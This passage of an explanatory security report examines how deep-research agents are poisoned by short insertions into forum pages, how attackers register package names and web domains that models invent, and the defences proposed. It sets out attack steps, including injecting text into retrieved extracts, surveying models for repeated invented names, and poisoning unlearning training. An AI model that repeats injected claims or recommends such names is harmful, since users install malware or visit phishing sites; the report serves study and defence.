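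Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech have made the best measurements of how a falsehood gets into answers to general questions. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* studies agents that run many searches and write a report from the results. The researchers gave three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a broadband contract. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages these systems retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. The systems also retrieved the same pages repeatedly. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions about products.

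An attacker could therefore succeed by commenting on a page that agents already retrieve, without having to build a page and get it to rank. To test this without posting anything, the team intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added about 13 words to the extract from one popular page. In one test, the team added a recommendation for an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas. The resulting report listed it among real restaurants as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

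For the attack to work, the search must return the altered page ($E$) and the report must then mention the invented name ($M$). No report mentioned the name without the page, so

$$P(M)=P(E)\times P(M\mid E)$$

Co-STORM retrieved the altered page in 60.6 per cent of runs, and 50.6 per cent of the resulting reports mentioned the name. Multiplying the two gives a success rate of 30.7 per cent. The three systems retrieved the page in 57 to 76 per cent of runs, and 38 to 51 per cent of the resulting reports mentioned the name. The paper's abstract applies the second range to all reports, which overstates the attack's success.

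How often reports mentioned an invented name also depended on the subject. Among reports by agents that had received the altered text, 67 to 100 per cent mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service, depending on the system, but at most 30 per cent mentioned an invented cryptocurrency. When the agents received whole Reddit threads, the added text made up no more than 4 per cent of a thread, yet 30 to 53 per cent of reports by agents that had received it mentioned the invented name.

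These rates probably don't carry over to the best current products. All three systems wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026. The team could not run the attack on commercial systems without posting falsehoods on the live web, so it could only compare the sources those systems cited. User-written pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI Deep Research, so the two may differ widely in how exposed they are. The main test also assumed that the comment would survive moderation and appear in the search engine's extract.

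Even so, the study gives some reason to think that a parent who asks a general question about supplements could hear of Ulvexa. If one of the better pages on the subject is a forum thread, a disinformer can add Ulvexa to it. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this with 460 questions about supplements with little good evidence behind them. Altering a single search result led Co-STORM to recommend an invented compound in 10 per cent of its reports.

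After a draft of the study attracted publicity, the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements realised that people were already targeting them with such posts and changed how they moderate. Reddit can ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to confirm that a human is behind them, Antipov (2026) reports in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit*, but this would not stop a marketer who types 13 words by hand.

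### Which falsehoods were corrected

DuckDuckGo's summary no longer appears to report Trump's death. Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the weakness he had exploited and were working on it, but Notopoulos found that his invented hot-dog title initially persisted after it was exposed.

Germain had also written an article about traffic police officers who were brilliant at hula-hooping. After the BBC published his story, Scientific American's interviewer searched for the best of these officers during the recording, and Google's AI Overview still described two of the invented ones and their achievements.

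Bixonimania has had the most thorough correction. The two preprints are offline, and Cureus retracted the paper that cited them. A search for the name can now also find accurate reports, such as Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Common Crawl may still hold copies of the preprints, but a model that learned the word from them can now find the truth if it searches.

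Yesilyurt has left stateglobe online with a notice about the experiment, but the notice doesn't correct the reports and articles that have already copied the site's numbers. Nobody can search for every invented percentage, whereas an editor who wanted to remove bixonimania from a journal could search for the word. Yesilyurt has not identified the academic paper or the Qatari group, so their readers have no way of knowing that they should check the numbers.

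## Malware registered under package names that models invent

Slopsquatting is the registration of package names that AI models have invented. It is dangerous because a malicious package can take over a computer as soon as someone installs it. Researchers have measured how often models invent such names, and at least one attacker has put malware under a name that a coding assistant could easily suggest. But none of the best-known incidents has been documented at every step from a model's answer to an infected computer.

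### From a suggestion to running code

An attacker finds names to register by asking one or more models many ordinary programming questions and noting which of the suggested packages don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) estimates that a large survey of this kind costs about $1,160 in fees to the AI companies. Uploading malware under an unregistered name is free and requires only an email address, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first upload. The attacker then waits for a model to suggest the same name to a programmer, as in the invoice files example.

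On npm, attackers can put the malware in a "preinstall" script. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* explains that npm runs such scripts without asking the user. The script runs even if the package is installed only because another package depends on it, so the programmer may never see the package's name.

A companion tool called npx downloads a package and runs it in one step. It asks for confirmation first, but the prompt shows only the package's name and version. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, admits in *npx Confusion* that he would simply have pressed "y".

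Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, described the attack in 2023, but it had no catchy name until April 2025. Andrew Nesbitt, who blogs about package registries, recalls in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) that Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation suggested "slopsquatting", from "AI slop" and "typosquatting", when the two were discussing package names that models invent. Nesbitt then posted the word online.

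### The 2024 baseline

The first large study, *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), used 16 models to write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the requests came from Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

Only 7 per cent of the output contained an install command, so the team also asked each model which packages its code needed and which the task called for. It counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from January 2024 lists of all PyPI and npm packages. Attackers might already have registered some invented names by then, in which case the true rates were higher.

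The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7 per cent did not exist. The rate was 5.2 per cent for commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7 per cent for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 per cent. Because most of the names came from follow-up questions, these figures mainly measure how often models invent names when a programmer asks what to install. They are less informative about how often a model writes a wrong install command unprompted.

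To measure how often models repeat invented package names, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced one and sent each request ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43 per cent of the requests and never came back for 39 per cent. Models therefore seem to produce some invented names almost every time and others only by chance. An attacker can tell them apart by repeating the same request a few times.

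Stricter sampling, which stops a model from choosing unlikely tokens, helps with some other errors but doesn't solve this problem. When Spracklen and colleagues tried it, the share of invented names rose slightly. A frequently repeated name presumably consists of tokens the model rates as most likely, so excluding unlikely tokens doesn't remove it.

Most invented names differed from real package names by more than a small misspelling. Of the Python names, only 13.4 per cent were within two single-character edits of a real package, while 48.6 per cent were at least six edits away. Another 8.7 per cent of the Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages, so the model had produced a real name for the wrong language.

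### Five newer models

Churilov sent the same requests to five newer models between 22 and 28 April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the study, from November 2026, replaces all the earlier figures because the previous versions had counted some correct code as hallucinated. For example, Python programmers install the imaging package as "Pillow" but load it with the line "import PIL".

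For the new version, Churilov looked up the remaining names in the live registries. A name counted as missing only if two separate methods failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Churilov also checked when each existing package had first appeared, to tell whether it existed when the model named it.

| Model | Invented share of all package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented name |
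|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, did about as well as the commercial ones. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented package names per mention but the lowest per answer, partly because it gave no usable code for 31.5 per cent of the requests. Churilov ran it with minimal reasoning to save money, so it may do better in normal use.

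The best rate in 2026 was almost the same as GPT-4 Turbo's in 2024, but the two studies aren't closely comparable, so this doesn't necessarily mean the leading models had stopped improving. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models. Churilov also removed several kinds of false alarm. The requests had been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training. Unlike many coding agents, none of the five models could look up a package before answering.

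The rate also depends on the request. All five models invented more names for requests written by a model than for requests from Stack Overflow. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found that current models almost never invented a package for the realistic tasks in a standard coding benchmark. The danger seems to come mainly from unusual requests.

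Small models that people run on their own computers still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7 per cent for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters. The model that named the most packages invented almost half of them.

### Why models agree on the wrong names

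In Churilov's study, all five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registers one of these names can therefore reach users of several companies' models. The shared names are less than 5 per cent of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but 42 per cent of all mentions of invented names. The count of shared names in previous versions of the study was 127, which included 26 correct import statements.

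Most invented names are still particular to one or a few models. Churilov measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of invented names they shared by the number that either had invented:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The average overlap between two models' invented package names was 0.22. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the largest overlap, at 0.34, with 344 shared names out of 1,005. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues found that 81 per cent of invented names were each invented by only one of their 16 models.

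Churilov suggests two reasons for the agreement. The first is that AI companies train their models on much the same web pages, and tutorials often refer to a package by a nickname. For example, ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, has an add-on that finds unused imports. The add-on's page on the npm registry, *eslint-plugin-unused-imports*, gives that full name in the install command but tells programmers to write just "unused-imports" in their settings. A person or a model that has seen many such settings files could easily mistake the short name for the package's name.

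The second reason is that models extend naming patterns too far. Code written with the JavaScript framework Ember imports modules whose names begin with "@ember/". Many of these modules come inside Ember's main package, but their names look like those of separate packages, so models output instructions to install them separately. Churilov did not test either explanation, and both may apply to the same name.

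Slight misspellings may also play a part. Of the 104 shared names, 54 are one edit away from a registered package. But PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so many invented names will be close to a real one by chance.

If models share their mistakes, asking a second model is a weak check. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a coding assistant that passed a request from Llama 3.1 8B to the larger Llama 3.3 70B whenever the smaller model kept suggesting suspicious packages. The larger model produced clean code in only 14 of 85 cases. These were difficult requests. Both models also came from Meta, and a model from another company might have done better.

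### How often someone registers an invented name

An accident also let Churilov examine whether publishing invented names leads to their registration. On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent the list of shared names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a company that checks packages for malware. The next day, Churilov mistakenly put the list in the study's public code repository, where it remained until 7 November. Early versions of the paper also contained 13 of the 104 names. The names that only some of the models had invented stayed private.

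Before looking up any registrations, Churilov wrote down a plan to compare the 104 published names with 128 unpublished ones that exactly four of the five models had invented, matching them by length and by how often the models produced them. Matching left 87 published names, none of which had been registered, and 101 unpublished names, two of which had. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

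Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the study's 2,282 invented names (1.1 per cent). The rate was nearly the same for published names (1 of 104) as for unpublished ones (24 of 2,178).

This is weak evidence that publication is harmless. With so few names, the study could reliably detect only an increase from 1 per cent to about 10.5 per cent or more. If publication had doubled the rate from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance of finding no registrations among 87 names would still have been about 17 per cent. The list may also have reached few people, since Churilov knows of only 20 downloads from an open archive and one public copy of the repository. A list in a widely read news article might have a different effect.

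One of the 25 registered packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was empty, and its owner said it reserved the name. The only registered name from the published list also led to an empty package. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, so the number of malicious packages could be anywhere from 1 to 23.

The study also doesn't show how many of these names people would have registered anyway. Models invent names that sound sensible, so a developer with a new package may choose the same name without consulting a model. Estimating how often this happens would require tracking registrations of equally sensible names that models had not suggested.

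Churilov also found that models suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with harmless placeholders, and PyPI had removed the other ten. Attackers may have picked some of the names because models suggested them, or they may have picked them for other reasons and the models may then have learned them from the web. Either way, models can keep suggesting a name after the malware is removed. If a registry deletes such a package and lets anyone reuse its name, another attacker can register a name that has already worked.

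### Three names and who held them

**huggingface-cli.** Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has a command-line tool called huggingface-cli, which comes in a package with a different name. Models kept telling people to install a package named after the tool, but no package on PyPI had that name. Lanyado, then working at Lasso Security, uploaded an empty package under it, as he describes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. He also uploaded one with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automatic scanners.

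In March 2024 Lanyado reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of the package in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* puts the figure lower, at more than 15,000, and says nobody knows whether AI-generated code led to them. People could also have guessed the package name, because it is the tool's real name. According to The Register's account of the test, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba had included the wrong command in the instructions for one of its projects. Anyone who followed those instructions would have installed the package without asking a model.

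An attacker registered `unused-imports`, the short name of an ESLint add-on. It was one of 126 malicious npm packages in a campaign that Koi Security discovered in October 2025 and named PhantomRaven. The packages were downloaded more than 86,000 times in total. npm had removed 21 of them in August, but the attacker uploaded another 80 over the next two months.

The packages looked harmless because they contained little more than a program that prints "Hello, world!". But each one named a dependency stored on the attacker's server instead of on npm. During installation, npm fetched that dependency and ran its preinstall script, which collected passwords and access tokens and sent them to the attacker. Security scanners usually didn't follow the outside link, and npm's website listed the packages as having no dependencies. OSV's public malware record, *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)*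 (2025), confirms the theft of access tokens and advises anyone who installed the package to treat the computer as fully compromised.

Koi Security calls this slopsquatting and says that some victims installed the packages on the advice of AI assistants, but its report doesn't include any model output recommending one of them. In Aikido's *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas writes that the names fit the pattern but that nobody can prove what the attacker intended. In early February 2026 the package still had 233 downloads a week, which Durnas thinks could come from AI advice, outdated instructions or other packages that list it as a dependency.

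Another possible explanation for at least part of the campaign is dependency confusion, an attack in which someone finds the name of a package that a company uses only internally and publishes malware under the same name on a public registry. Some installers choose whichever package has the higher version number, so the attacker picks a very high one. The only malicious version of unused-imports in OSV's record is 9.9.0, and many of the other PhantomRaven names look like those of particular companies' internal packages. The attacker may have been trying several tricks at once.

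Nesbitt worries that the two attacks could merge. A model might learn a company's internal package names from leaked code and suggest them to the company's programmers after an attacker has registered those names publicly. He had found no case of this as of his writing in December 2025.

The package name react-codeshift combines the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Nobody held it until Eriksen registered it on 14 January 2026. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces it to 47 AI-written skills that someone had added to a public code repository three months earlier. By the time Eriksen registered the name, people had copied the skills into 237 repositories, mostly unchanged.

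In Eriksen's experience, a newly claimed name gets 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from scanners and backup services, and then none. This package, which contained no malware and harmed no one, continued to get one to four a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents that followed the skills' instructions, which is plausible, although download counts don't show whether an agent or a person downloaded the package.

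The model only had to invent this name once, because people then spread it by copying files. The 2024 figures on repetition therefore understate the danger of names that end up in shared instructions. People can also write wrong commands. Eriksen found one in the official documentation of MikroORM, a database tool, for running a package that nobody had published.

Lasso, Koi and Aikido all sell security products, so they benefit from attention to this threat. Their reports are still good evidence that malware existed under one of these names and that the other two were available to register. They contain much less evidence about the role of AI advice in the downloads.

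### What registries can do

A registry can refuse to let anyone register a name. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some spellings as equivalent. Its security team reviewed Churilov's earlier, longer list and reported that these rules left 41 names open to registration. The team did not identify those names, so nobody outside PyPI knows how many of the 88 PyPI names on the current list an attacker could register.

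Reserving a prefix protects every name that starts with it. On npm, only the organisation behind Ember can publish under "@ember/", which makes four of the 16 shared npm names useless to attackers. According to Socket, an outsider could register the other 12. Lanyado found that the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform also reserves names that start with "Microsoft", "Google" or the prefix Amazon uses for its tools. Reserved prefixes work well for big companies but don't protect invented names that belong to no one.

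npm also rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones, which stops only those invented names that look like near-misspellings. Making the rule stricter would also affect honest developers. With millions of names already in use, 81 of the 104 shared names are within two edits of a registered one, and many harmless new names would be too.

Blocking all invented names is impractical, since Spracklen and colleagues counted 205,474 in one study. But the 104 shared names accounted for 42 per cent of the invented mentions in Churilov's study, so a short blocklist could remove a large part of the risk. The list would need regular updates, because new models will presumably invent other names. It would also prevent developers from using some sensible names.

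Registries have the best information for drawing up such a list. When an installation fails because nobody has registered the package's name, the registry can log the request as a "404" error. These logs show which missing names people and agents actually try to install, which a survey of model answers can't show. But a criminal who obtained the logs would know which names to register, and Nesbitt has heard people call them "toxic waste" for this reason. A registry could avoid much of the risk by using the logs itself and never publishing them.

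Researchers face the same problem. Spracklen and colleagues share their full list of invented package names only with verified researchers, but Churilov's accident shows how easily such a list can leak.

### Detectors that read package metadata

Checking whether a suggested package exists no longer helps once an attacker has registered the name. Hillah and colleagues therefore also look at a package's metadata, such as its age, its number of releases and whether it names an author. They express the result as a probability:

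$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $H$ means that a model invented the name or that an attacker has registered it, and $E$ is the evidence from the registry. A company can then block packages above one probability threshold and have a person review those above a lower one.

The researchers tested this on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. The metadata flagged ten pieces that a plain existence check had passed, a difference the researchers calculate would rarely arise by chance. But all ten flags came from two packages, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent cases. The detector gave these packages a probability of about 30 per cent, and the researchers stress that both may be legitimate. The test shows that metadata can pick out new and obscure packages, but it included no known attack.

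Raj and Sahu report that their detector flagged 179 package names in code from two Llama models, and that about half of those names already existed on PyPI. They describe these existing packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. If that were right, checking whether a package exists would miss about half of the flagged names.

Much of that half is correct code, however. The name "pil" accounts for 36 of the 90 flags on existing packages, and "import PIL" is the correct way to load Pillow. Five more names on the list are also correct imports of well-known packages, and the six together account for 54 of the 90 flags. A warning may still be useful, because anyone who installs a package by the name in the import line will get the wrong one. But the model did not invent these names, and Churilov excluded most cases of this kind.

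Two features, the number of maintainers and a link to GitHub, provide 82 per cent of the information that Raj and Sahu's detector uses. An attacker can add a link to a package page in a minute and list a second account as a maintainer. A package's age and release history are harder to fake, although a patient attacker can register a name and wait. A metadata detector will therefore catch careless attackers more reliably than careful ones, and it will also flag legitimate new packages.

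### Training models not to invent names

AI developers can also make models invent fewer package names. One approach is RAG, which here means giving the model a few names of real packages suited to the task before it answers. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, this cut the average rate of invented names for Python from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tried training models further on answers without invented names. One DeepSeek model's rate fell from 16.1 to 2.7 per cent, but the share of coding problems it solved also fell, from 51.4 to 25.3 per cent.

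Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, have since found a way to avoid most of that damage. Their method, adaptive unlearning, has the model answer coding requests and compares every package name in its answers with a saved copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the listed names more likely and the missing ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before. When a request no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues. The training minimises a sum of three terms:

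$$\mathcal{L}=1.00\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{listed}}+1.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{missing}}+1.00\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to produce listed names, and the second falls as it becomes less likely to produce unlisted ones. The third covers all other tokens, and the model's coding ability got much worse when the team left those tokens out of training.

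After training, the share of invented package names from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 21.2 to 2.6 per cent, and its average score on coding tests rose slightly. For a larger one, the share fell from 27.8 to 6.1 per cent, but its coding score dropped by about four points. The team trained the models on only 20 requests and tested them on 40 rewordings of those requests, so the results show that the improvement carries over to new wordings, but not whether it carries over to new tasks.

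The method also relies on PyPI's list being right. Churilov says Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this by registering invented names before the training, which they call "oracle poisoning". The malware's name would then be on the list and move from the second term of the sum to the first, so training would make the model more likely to recommend it.

This would probably seldom happen by chance, since Churilov found that only about 1 per cent of invented names were registered within six months. But that average includes many names that a model produced only once, and an attacker who wanted to poison the training would register the names that models repeat most. The damage could also last. PyPI can delete a malicious package in minutes, but the model would keep recommending it until the developer retrained the model.

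Developers could guard against this by treating a package as real only if it has existed for years and has many users. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues did something similar when they used the 20,000 most popular packages on PyPI for their RAG test. An attacker would find it much harder to get a package onto such a list than to register a name. But unlearning with a list like that would also train the model to avoid good packages that are new or little used, and programmers with unusual tasks are most likely to need them.

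## Phishing sites on web addresses that models invent

Models invent web addresses much as they invent package names. A phantom domain is a domain that a model has made up for a real organisation and that an attacker has registered or could register, for example to host a fake login page. Security companies have found large numbers of phantom domains and have seen attackers register names that models had already produced, but it is much less clear whether any of these attackers got the names from a model.

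### Wrong login addresses

In 2025 Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the websites of 50 brands, using the kind of question someone might ask after losing a bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains, of which 64 belonged to the right brand and 5 to unrelated businesses. The other 28 were unregistered, inactive or "parked", meaning registered but showing only a placeholder page.

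Netcraft's figures count each domain once, however often the models gave it, so they don't support the company's conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gives a bank's correct address 99 times and a wrong one once, half of the domains it gave are wrong, but only 1 per cent of its answers are.

### 2.1 million addresses for 913 brands

The largest survey is Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published on 30 June 2026. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells domain filtering. The team's software looked up the products and websites of 913 brands and wrote 685,339 questions about them. Unit 42 then put the questions to two unnamed models, both small, cheap versions released in April and June 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of December 2026.

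Unit 42 ran each model at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.5. Temperature is a setting that controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. The answers contained 2.1 million different URLs, of which 37 per cent did not work. The share was 35 per cent at the lowest temperature, 33 per cent at the middle and 43 per cent at the highest, so making the models more predictable did not stop them from inventing addresses.

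Unit 42 designed the questions to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise (for example, that a company has a certain portal). The rates therefore show what an attacker could find by trying, and ordinary users would probably see fewer invented addresses.

Unit 42 counts about 250,000 unregistered domains among the dead URLs. But it also says that only 87,630 of those URLs had an invented main domain, and that the rest had an invented page or subdomain (the part in front of the main domain) on a domain that existed. These figures seem inconsistent, because 87,630 URLs can't contain 250,000 unregistered main domains. Unit 42 may have classed an address as an invented subdomain whenever it had an extra part in front, even if nobody had registered the main domain. Several of its published examples have this form.

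An attacker would want only the most predictable of these names, and Unit 42 ranks them by two measures. "Thermal hallucination persistence" is how consistently a model produces a domain across temperatures. A name that appears only at temperature 1.5 may be a fluke, but one that also appears at 0.1 is close to the model's most likely output, so many users are likely to receive it. "Cross-model hallucination consensus" is whether different models give the same invented domain for the same question. As with packages, such a name can reach users of several chatbots. Unit 42 doesn't give a formula for either measure or report how many of the 250,000 domains scored highly.

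### The 13,229 malicious URLs

The models also produced 13,229 URLs (0.61 per cent) that security databases already listed as malicious. Two-thirds of them led to malware and 16 per cent to phishing. Ordinary search results contain malicious sites too. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) puts the share of malicious domains at 0.42 per cent for Bing and 0.23 per cent for Google. The comparison is rough because Unit 42 counted URLs rather than domains.

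The figure also does not show that attackers had registered 13,229 invented names, because models can repeat malicious addresses they learned in training. In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) gave four models programming requests based on the content of known scam pages. On average, 4.2 per cent of the resulting programs contained a malicious URL.

In another reported case, a model's answer led directly to a loss. In November 2024 ChatGPT wrote a cryptocurrency trading program for a user. When the user ran it, the program sent the private key of their wallet to a scammer's web address, and they lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. The trading platform had no official interface for such programs, and scammers had published documentation for a fake one on GitHub and other popular sites. The address existed before ChatGPT suggested it, so it was not a phantom domain.

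### Montana Empire

On 8 March 2026, Unit 42's system collected 13 URLs on one unregistered domain, whose name resembled that of a national postal service's online marketplace. Both models had produced the domain, and it appeared at all three temperatures. In the published examples, the models had put words such as "admin" or "billing" in front of it. Anyone who registered the domain would control every such address. Unit 42 put the domain on a watchlist within the week.

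An attacker registered the domain on 31 March, 23 days after the prediction, and set up a copy of the marketplace there. Unit 42 detected the registration the same day. It found an archive on the site's server containing the complete phishing kit, Montana Empire, which the attacker had prepared before registering the domain.

The kit continually copies the real shop to keep the fake one up to date. It intercepts card payments and bank transfers and collects data from victims' identity documents. A human operator can use a control panel to pass on the one-time passwords that victims type in. The operator can also change the receiving bank account by sending commands over Telegram.

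The archive also held a project folder from an AI coding assistant. Session logs showed that the attacker had used the assistant to copy the shop's pages, write the server code and build the Telegram connection. Unit 42 calls this a "full cycle" in which the attacker and Unit 42's own system both found the domain through a model's prediction. But the uses of the assistant that Unit 42 found in the logs do not include choosing the domain.

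### Why a new domain passes the filters

Many web filters rely on blocklists of reported addresses or on reputation scores based on a domain's past behavior. A new domain has no reports and no history, so these filters have no basis for blocking it. *LLMs are One-Shot URL Classifiers and Explainers* (2024) points out that a phishing campaign may already have succeeded by the time its addresses reach a blocklist. Unit 42 saw phantom domains go from registration to malicious content within hours. Attackers can delay detection further by showing automated scanners a harmless page.

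Every new phishing domain has the same advantage, whether a person or a model invented its name. A phantom domain also gives the attacker a way to reach victims without sending a suspicious email, because a trusted assistant gives them the address. However, Unit 42 doesn't report any victims who reached one of the sites this way.

Filters can also use information other than reputation. *PhishReplicant* (2023) describes a system that looks for new domains whose names resemble those of earlier phishing sites. In four weeks, the system detected 3,498 domains that attackers had acquired, and 2,821 of them hosted phishing within a month. A company can also block every domain less than a few weeks old, though this blocks some legitimate sites too.

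### Whether attackers consulted a model

Unit 42 says that attackers are "actively weaponizing" invented domains. It describes six cases, with the brand names removed:

| Organisation imitated | Form of the name | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Postal service's marketplace | Similar to the real name | 23 days after prediction |
| National postal service | Name ending in "post-app" | 51 days after prediction |
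| Sports betting company | Brand and "-login" | 45 days after prediction |
| Rival betting company | Brand and "-es" | 40 days after prediction |
| Regional European bank | Brand and "empresas" ("companies") | 35 days after prediction, but not for the first time |
| Large bank in the United Arab Emirates | Brand and "business" | 11 months before prediction |

Most of these names join a brand to an ordinary word. Attackers were using such names long before chatbots existed. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Kintis, Miramirkhani and Lever, 2017) used almost six years of domain records to show that this practice, which it called combosquatting, was growing year by year. Real companies name their websites in a similar way, and models generate names that follow the same patterns, so a model and an attacker can arrive at the same name independently. The names that Unit 42 ranks highest are the most predictable,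 and also the ones an attacker is most likely to think of unaided.

Some matches would also occur by chance. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report finds cybersquatting is on the rise and targeting major brands* (2020), Unit 42 counted 13,857 new domains imitating well-known brands in one December, before ChatGPT existed. At that rate, about 40,000 would be registered in three months, or about 8,000 for each of the five predictions that came true. With 250,000 names on a watchlist, five matches would be unsurprising even if no attacker had consulted a model.

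Part of Unit 42's argument is that both models came out before attackers registered the malicious domains, so the models must have invented the names instead of learning them in training. This is a good argument for Montana Empire, since a model released in mid-2025 could not have been trained on text about a phishing site set up in March 2026. But the dates don't show whether the attacker got the name from the model, which had been available for months, or thought of it independently.

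The argument is weaker for the two banks. Someone had held the European bank's phantom domain before the registration that Unit 42 detected, so the models may have seen it in training. An attacker registered the Emirati bank's domain on 1 April 2025, before at least one of the two models was released. Unit 42 treats this case as confirmation and writes that models and human attackers "independently converged" on the name. That description is fair, but it supports the view that the attacker chose the name by coincidence rather than by asking a model, unless the attacker had asked an older one.

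Researchers have also predicted phishing domains that a chatbot would be unlikely to suggest. *Researchers Identify AliExpress Phishing Domains Before Registration* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company EfficientIP flagged ten domains on 9 June 2026. Each name consisted of a digit and five letters. The domains went live 23 days later, on 2 July, and led visitors to a fake AliExpress site. EfficientIP hasn't explained how it identified them, but its success shows that a correct prediction doesn't reveal where the attacker got the name.

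The two betting domains are perhaps the best hint that an attacker consulted a model. One person or group registered both within 18 minutes and aimed both sites at Bangladesh. The ending "-es" usually indicates a Spanish site, so it is odd for a Bengali one. The attacker may have been working from a list, though the list need not have come from a model.

Logs of an attacker asking a model for addresses would be much stronger evidence, as would a comparison with equally plausible names that no model had produced. The evidence on packages lacks that comparison too. An earlier study of mistyped links, which its researchers also called phantom domains, shows how useful such controls are. *We analysed the entire web and found a cybersecurity threat*, published in The Conversation, describes how they bought 51 domains that existing web pages linked to by mistake and found that 88 per cent of them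 received more traffic than similar new domains without such links. Nobody seems to have done the same for domains that chatbots suggest, which would show how many people or agents follow the links.

An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, repeats the causal claim, stating that hallucinations directly contributed to actual harm, but it offers no evidence beyond Unit 42's.

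### Models that search

A model that searches the web can copy an address from a page instead of guessing it. In a later test, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links, and about 50 of the answers (1.7 per cent) included malicious links. The 1.7 per cent can't be compared with the 34 per cent from 2025, which counted domains the brand didn't own, most of them inactive.

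A model that searches the web can also find a fake page that already exists, as happened with the cloned shops. When Netcraft asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link led to an imitation on Google Sites, a free hosting service.

Searching the web doesn't entirely stop models from inventing links either. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave in answers to research questions. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy. The share of invented links ranged from 3.0 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3 per cent for Google's deep research agent. These figures include invented pages on real websites, whose domains an outsider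 can't register.

### Watchlists and defensive registration

A watchlist of predicted domains is useful even if attackers don't consult models, as long as they tend to choose the same names that models predict. A security company can block a listed domain before anyone registers it, which does no harm while there is no site to visit. It can also watch new registrations and inspect a site on its first day, as Unit 42 did with Montana Empire.

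Unit 42 removes a domain from the watchlist if its new owner turns out to be honest, but it doesn't say how often this happens, so readers can't tell how many false alarms the list produces. It is also unclear whether asking models works better than joining each brand name to a few hundred common words. Like the lists of invented package names, the watchlist has to stay private.

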